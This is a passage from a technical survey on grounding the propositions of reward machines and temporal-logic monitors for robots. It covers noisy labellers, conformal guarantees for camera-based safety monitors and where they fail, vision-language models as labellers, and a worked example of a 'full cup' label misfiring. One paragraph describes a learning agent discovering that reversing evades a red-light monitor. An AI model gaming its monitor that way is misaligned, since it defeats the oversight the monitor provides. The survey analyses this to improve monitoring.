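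Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared the filter with the two simpler methods on a simulated robot arm, using labels that came originally from a pretrained model, a type of labeller covered in the next section. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Task | Hard labels | Independent updating | Filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
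| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating was never better than hard labels here. The filter matched the true labels on three of the four tasks, although the labeller was right about "the window is fully open" on only 58% of images, compared with 64% for always answering "no". The filter gives such readings little weight and can probably make up for them with the lock readings, which were more than 98% accurate.

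Closing and locking was the exception. Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels for a closed drawer and window, which were the least reliable in the set. But a different learning algorithm achieved a success rate of 0.92 with the same labels, so label errors can't be the whole explanation. In two other environments, where the labels were almost perfect, all the methods performed about equally well.

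The filter accounts for links between propositions at the same moment, but it treats errors at different moments as independent. Suppose the agent stands on a plain cell that the labeller always reports as "red" with no shape. If the same prior applies before and after success, the probability of success rises from 0.06 to 0.47 after ten such readings. Prob-IRM's tracker has the same weakness. Direct prediction is a possible remedy, but *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* objects that it requires perfect labels during training.

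### Guarantees for a monitor that sees only images

A monitor checks a formula while a robot is running and raises an alarm if the formula fails. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) attaches a statistical guarantee to such verdicts. Its formulas use signal temporal logic, so their basic statements are conditions on numbers, such as "the nearest pedestrian is at least 1 metre away". A network estimates how much each condition holds by from images. The monitor subtracts a margin for error from each estimate and certifies the condition only if the result isn't negative.

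The margin comes from conformal prediction. Suppose engineers record 99 drives with known distances and note how much the network overestimates the distance in each. For a 90% guarantee, they set the margin to the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the margin is about 0.9 metres. In a new drive of the same kind, the error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it exceeds the margin at most 10% of the time. This argument needs no model of the camera or the network, but it does require the drives to be exchangeable, which means that the order of the 100 drives carries no information, so the new one can't come from a different source.

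One calibrated set of margins works for every formula that combines a fixed list of timed conditions with "and" and "or", which restores some of the reuse that direct prediction loses. In this logic, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. If every input is at least as large as its lower bound, the result is at least as large as the value computed from those bounds.

Hoxha and colleagues compared two versions of the monitor. The step-by-step version estimates the current values and combines them over time, while the direct version estimates timed conditions, such as "clear ahead for the last 16 steps". In a simulated crossroads where that condition always held, the direct version certified it at 87% of time steps and the step-by-step version at 60%. On recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the figures were 86% and 74%. The images were simple overhead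 drawings of the recorded traffic, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of glare or dirty lenses.

The guarantee behind these figures covers only one randomly chosen moment in each drive. When Hoxha and colleagues required the bound to hold throughout a drive with 90% probability, the direct version's 87% fell to 37%. Errors can also be concentrated in the dangerous moments. One condition in the Waymo data held at 96% of time steps, and the direct version wrongly certified it at 32% of the remaining steps. Those errors made up only 1.3% of all steps, well within the permitted 10%.

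Conformal prediction can also calibrate a labeller's threshold. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define a proposition by reference images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the proposition counts as true if the current image's list is close enough to a reference image's. For each calibration run, they find the largest distance at which the proposition was really true, then set the threshold high enough to cover this distance in most runs. For a simulated car reaching a goal, this raised the share of true cases detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

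This guarantee limits missed detections but not false ones. It therefore suits "never lava" better than "eventually charger", where the higher threshold makes a false success more likely.

### When the new drives are different

None of these guarantees carries over automatically to a new environment. In the example with 99 drives, suppose fog doubles every error. The errors then range from 0 to 2 metres, so the margin of 0.9 metres covers only 45% of drives. A change in dynamics can have a similar effect without altering the camera, as in the earlier example of wind and glare. Hoxha and colleagues drew their Waymo calibration and test scenarios at random from the same set, and refer readers to other methods for handling a shift between the two.

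Those methods need some information about the new conditions. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that real settings frequently violate exchangeability. Its method learns formulas from trajectories and gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new ones, though weighting can't help with situations missing from the calibration data. The method requires limited data from the new setting and an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of trajectory is there.

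*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two alternatives, robust and adaptive conformal prediction. The robust method's guarantee holds as long as the shift stays within a limit chosen in advance. The adaptive method can handle any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It adjusts its margin based on its past errors, so it needs the true values soon after each prediction. A robot that forecasts its own position gets that feedback within seconds, but one that detects lava only by camera may never learn whether its labels were correct.

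A learning agent can also cause the shift. If engineers calibrate a red-light monitor on cars that drive forwards, the guarantee covers only forward driving. An agent that then trains against the monitor's output may discover that reversing avoids the alarm, and its new drives are no longer exchangeable with the calibration drives. The engineers can recalibrate on the trained agent's drives, but if the agent keeps learning, they have to do so again each time its behaviour changes.

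## Can pretrained models supply the labels in any environment?

The labellers described so far learned what lava or a charger looks like from examples or rewards collected in one environment. A pretrained vision-language model may not need this step. It has learned from vast collections of images and text, so it can often judge whether "the cup is full" is true in a kitchen it has never seen. An engineer could then keep the formula, describe each proposition in a sentence and use the same labeller in every environment. This works only if the model's answers are right and each sentence means what the demonstrator meant.

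### Asking about each image

The simplest design is to ask the model about each proposition at each step. Li and colleagues tried this in their Traffic Light environment with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They took 100 episodes of random driving, drew each moment as a picture of the grid, and asked GPT-4o for the colour of the cell containing the car. They then passed its answers to the two simpler tracking methods, hard labels and independent updating, and measured how much probability each method assigned to the true state of the reward machine.

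GPT-4o was nearly as useful as a network trained on labelled data from the same environment, and far more useful than a network with random weights. This is encouraging because GPT-4o had no labelled examples from Traffic Light. But Traffic Light's flat coloured cells are much easier to read than photographs of a street. Li and colleagues also didn't train an agent on these labels, so the test can't show whether an agent would learn to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes.

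The question depended on knowledge of the environment. It was about the colour of a cell, and someone had to know that a red cell at the junction means "crossed on red". A robot in a real street would need a different question. Newer models would probably read the pictures better, but any model would still have to guess the light's colour when the car reverses.

Accuracy can also differ widely between propositions in a single environment. In the robot-arm experiments of the previous section, a pretrained model's accuracy was very different for the locks and the window. An engineer therefore has to test the model's accuracy on each proposition separately, and again in each new environment.

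Such a test takes a lot of labelling. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the engineer has to check 299 randomly chosen images and find no errors, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. For eleven propositions, that means about 3,300 human judgements per environment. To check for missed detections of lava, the engineer would need 299 images that show lava. So people still have to label images for testing, even when pretraining removes the need for training labels.

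A question about an image must also specify how long a "moment" lasts. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) uses temporal logic to check whether a system has retrieved the right parts of a video. In its example, the question is what topping a woman adds after she pours hot water and spoons yogurt into a bowl. The formula requires "pours water" and "spoons yogurt" to be true in the same moment, and "adds strawberry" to be true eventually. If a moment is one frame, the woman has to pour and spoon simultaneously, but if it is a half-minute clip, she can do one after the other. Whether the video satisfies the formula can therefore depend on the length of a moment, even if every label is correct.

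### Having a model write the labelling code

In a simulator, a model can write the labelling function instead of supplying the labels itself. *ARM-FM* gives GPT-4o a description of the task and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o writes a reward machine, along with Python code that detects the machine's events and an English instruction for each of its states. A second model criticises the draft, and GPT-4o revises it. The Python code then does the labelling, so training needs no further queries.

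Agents trained this way solved three long gridworld tasks on which the comparison methods made no progress. In Craftium, a three-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. Nobody had to correct the reward machine for that task. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o's knowledge of similar games.

People had to make corrections elsewhere. In one gridworld, the first draft had no transition for dropping the key, so an agent that picked up the key and dropped it would still have counted as holding it. GPT-4o added the transition after a person pointed out the error, which more accurate detection of the existing events would not have fixed. The other corrections concerned rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, for example, agents learned to grasp an object but not to move it to its destination until a person rescaled the rewards.

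A larger test used open-source models to write machines and labelling code for 1,000 gridworld tasks. Larger models were correct more often, and Mistral-Small was better at writing the machines than the labelling code. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, graded the outputs. The experiments trained agents on only a few of these tasks, so for most of them the only evidence of correctness is Qwen3-30B's grade. Those grades may also be biased towards Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest models in the test, because it belongs to the same family as the grader.

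Each simulator still needs its own labelling function, but writing one takes only a few calls to a model. The benefit is smaller for a physical kitchen because it has no internal records for the code to read. The framework allows the code to query another model, but the labels then depend again on a model's judgement of images. The paper claims transfer only to new combinations of familiar subtasks within one domain.

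### Training a labeller once and composing its outputs

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a 2025 paper by some of the researchers behind the Traffic Light test, trains a small labeller on a fixed set of labelled recordings. The agent can then attempt any task whose reward machine uses the same vocabulary. To learn a new task, it runs the labeller on each state, passes the labels to the reward machine and learns from the resulting rewards, without receiving any true rewards.

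The experiments use two simulated environments. GeoGrid is an eight-by-eight grid with six coloured shapes in random places, and its propositions are "red", "green", "blue", "triangle" and "circle". The team recorded 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves each. In DrawerWorld, a robot gripper can open two drawers and lift three boxes. Its eleven propositions cover which drawers are open, which boxes the gripper has lifted and which box is in which drawer. The team steered the gripper by hand for 350 recordings. In each one, it handles at most one box, apart from accidental bumps. A hand-written function labelled every step.

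A labeller alone isn't enough in DrawerWorld, because a gripper moving at random almost never lifts a box and so almost never earns a reward. The method therefore also learns, from the same recordings, how close each state is to making a given proposition true or false. If the agent is k steps away, the ideal value is γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor (0.97 in GeoGrid). For a condition with "and", the method takes the smaller of the two values, and for "or", the larger. The method can estimate a value for all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) logically different conditions in GeoGrid from just ten values, one for each of the five propositions and their negations.

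These estimates can be wrong even if the ten values are perfect. Suppose the nearest red object is a circle two steps away, the nearest triangle is green and three steps away, and the only red triangle is ten steps away. The values for "red" and "triangle" are 0.94 and 0.91, so the estimate for "red and triangle" is 0.91. The correct value is 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74. Taking the smaller value can only overestimate an "and", and taking the larger can only underestimate an "or".

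The agent combines the estimate for each transition of the reward machine with a rough value for the state it leads to. It uses the result only for potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The team left the discount factor out of the shaping term because training then worked much better, though this weakens the theoretical guarantee.

The table compares the agent's scores, under the true labels, with those of the recordings.

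| Task | Average in the recordings | Best recording | Agent | Agent without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| All six objects, in a fixed order of colours | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| One object of each colour in order, never a triangle | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 41.7 | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
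| Find the green box and lift it | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order, although no recording shows that task. Methods that learned whole tasks from the same data did badly. One trained a network to predict the rewards for each complete task. In DrawerWorld, the agent trained this way scored highly according to that network but close to zero according to the true labels.

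This is strong evidence that an agent can combine separately grounded propositions into behaviour absent from its data. It doesn't test transfer between environments, because the objects move around but their appearance and the dynamics stay the same. In DrawerWorld, the agent also receives the positions of the boxes as numbers instead of images. If the dynamics changed, for example because of wind, the labeller could still be right, but the estimates of how close each state is to a goal would be out of date. Even without such a change, the agent found and lifted the green box in only 61% of episodes, its weakest result.

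The method also relies on a hand-written labelling function for its recordings, though the paper suggests human annotators as an alternative. A pretrained model could label the recordings instead in a reasonable time. If a model takes a tenth of a second per answer and 16 copies run in parallel, labelling the 500,000 GeoGrid steps for five propositions would take about 4.3 hours. Querying the model at every step of a 15-million-step training run would take about 5.4 days, whereas the paper's runs took up to six hours. However, the small labeller trained on the pretrained model's labels would learn its mistakes too.

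The same paper shows that pretrained models are good at writing the task specification itself. GPT-4o and o3, both OpenAI models, each wrote five reward machines for each of four GeoGrid tasks described in English. All of o3's machines were correct. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but failed all five attempts at the fourth, each time because of a single wrong transition in a machine that needs about ten states. Neither model saw the grid. Both were given the meaning of each proposition in the prompt, and the trained labeller connected those meanings to the environment.

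### Combining robot behaviours at run time

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* combines behaviours without training on the new task. One network learns from demonstrations to propose short movements. A second network predicts the next label change each movement is likely to lead to. The robot chooses the movement whose predicted labels bring the automaton closest to acceptance.

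The automaton for "avoid lava until charged" shows how the choice works. Suppose *charged* has a value of 1, *waiting* 0.9 and *failed* 0, and for one movement the network predicts "charger" with probability 0.9 and "lava" with probability 0.05. Treating the two as independent gives a 0.9 chance of *charged*, 0.095 of *waiting* and 0.005 of *failed*, so the movement scores about 0.99. A movement with the two predictions reversed scores about 0.14. The independence assumption can lead the robot to choose badly when propositions are linked, and because the robot looks only one label change ahead, it is not guaranteed to complete the task.

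In a simulated navigation task, the robot trained only on trips to single goals, yet it completed every tested sequence of up to five goals. In CALVIN, a simulated table with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door, it learned from six hours of unstructured human play and then averaged a 94.3% success rate on six composite instructions. The method also worked on a physical arm that picks up a box of crackers and pours from it into either of two bowls, and the arm succeeded in all five trials of a repeating task.

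All of this assumes a fixed vocabulary and a known labelling function. In CALVIN, the labels come from the simulator's internal state. On the physical arm, a pretrained system called FoundationPose tracks the position and angle of the cracker box, and fixed rules turn these into labels. Engineers decided which angles count as pouring. Since the labels depend only on the box's position and angle, tilting an empty box over the left bowl would presumably count as pouring too. The paper acknowledges that the method can't handle instructions about new objects or relations, and suggests learning their grounding from images and language in future.

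Another approach has no separate labeller. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, train a robot model that maps a temporal-logic formula and the current observations directly to actions. The formula makes the order of the task explicit, but the meaning of each proposition is encoded in the network's weights, so this design has the same drawback as a reward over raw observations.

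### How near is "near"?

Many everyday words have no fixed boundary. In *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model chooses the words but doesn't set their boundaries. It is given a video of a task, describes it using eleven predicates, such as "near", "grasped" and "static", and then writes temporal formulas, leaving all distances and times blank. If the video shows something important that the predicates don't cover, the model has to report the missing concept instead of inventing a predicate. This could reveal some gaps in a vocabulary, though a video of a successful run is unlikely to show a hazard such as an open lift shaft.

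The method fills in each formula's missing values using the robot's own successful runs. For a condition such as "near", the threshold is typically the distance that 95% of the measurements from those runs fall within. The method then tests the formulas on other successful runs and keeps those that hold in about 90% of them. Across four simulated tasks, robots trained on these formulas reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of episodes and were still there at the end in 67.0%. With the simulator's hand-designed rewards, the figures were 81.5% and 59.5%.

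A fitted threshold can go wrong, as in one task where the robot has to stand a tall, narrow peg on its end. The formula inferred from the demonstration requires the robot to let go of the peg and the peg to stay still. Under the fitted threshold, the peg counts as "upright" at tilts of up to 15.9°, but it falls over at 11.8°. The robot got the peg upright in 59% of episodes, but the peg was upright at the end in only 5%, because the robot often let go too soon.

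Testing the formula on successful runs couldn't catch this error, because a looser threshold only makes those runs more likely to pass. The right threshold also depends on the peg. If the peg is a uniform block, its tipping angle depends on the ratio of its width to its height, so a peg of the same height but twice as wide would stand until tilted about 22.7°. The threshold of 15.9° would be safe for that peg, even though the word "upright" and the formula would be the same.

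Atasever and colleagues also compared three vision-language models on a video of a dog running on a treadmill. A four-legged robot kept to all nine commanded speeds with formulas from GPT-5.6 or Qwen 3.8, but never kept to the fastest three with formulas from Gemini 3.1. The numerical thresholds also differed, so this doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 understood the video less well. A foot counted as in "contact" within 3 millimetres of the ground in the Gemini version and within 1 millimetre in the other two. The Gemini version also allowed the body less than half as much forward and backward tilt.

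### What a picture leaves out

Some facts are hidden from the camera, however good the model is. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty, so "the cup is full" may be easy to judge in a kitchen with a ceiling camera but impossible in one with a camera at counter height. A robot can sometimes solve this by changing its viewpoint or weighing the mug, but querying the model again on the same view seldom helps.

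Local conventions cause a different problem. Pressing the top of a light switch usually turns the light off in Britain and on in the United States. A model can label "the light is on" correctly in both countries if the bulb is visible, but if only the switch is visible, it also has to identify the country. Household rules are harder still, because "the clean towels" may be on the left-hand hook in one home and in the cupboard in another. A broadly trained model may have learned national conventions better than the engineer has, but someone has to give it a particular family's rules.

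### A full cup in two homes

A label can be correct in every home and still not match what the demonstrator meant. Suppose a carer shows a robot how to prepare a rehydration drink for a patient who needs between 190 and 210 millilitres. The cups in this home hold 220 millilitres, and the carer always stops pouring at about 200. An engineer watches and writes "eventually the cup is full". The robot then moves to a second home, where the mugs hold 350 millilitres. The pretrained model labels a cup as full when the drink reaches 90% of its capacity, which is a reasonable use of the word.

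| | First home | Second home |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cup | 220 ml | 350 ml |
| Amounts that the model labels "full" | 198 ml or more | 315 ml or more |
| Amounts that the carer meant | 190 to 210 ml | 190 to 210 ml |
| Where the robot stops pouring | 198 ml | 315 ml |

The model makes no mistake in either home. In the first, "full" and "about 200 millilitres" cover slightly different amounts, but the robot stops at an amount that satisfies both. In the second, no amount satisfies both, and the patient gets more than one and a half times the intended amount. The problem resembles a reasoning shortcut because a wrong meaning fits all the evidence, but here the wrong meaning is the word's ordinary one.

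A demonstration in the second home could help the learner choose between the candidates, though more from the first home wouldn't. The carer would stop at 200 millilitres with the mug 57% full, which violates "eventually the cup is full". Suppose the learner has ten demonstrations from the first home and this one, and random behaviour would satisfy each candidate 10% of the time. By the score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, "eventually about 200 millilitres" gets 2.30 and "eventually the cup is full" gets 1.80. The learner can choose the first only if someone has put "about 200 millilitres" in the vocabulary. To label that proposition, the robot then needs a scale or the size of each mug.

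A capable pretrained model might avoid the mistake if it were given more context than the sentence, such as the fact that the drink is for a patient. It could then infer that the amount matters more than the level in the cup, or generate a question for the carer. To get this benefit, an engineer has to give the model the purpose of the task along with the names of the propositions.
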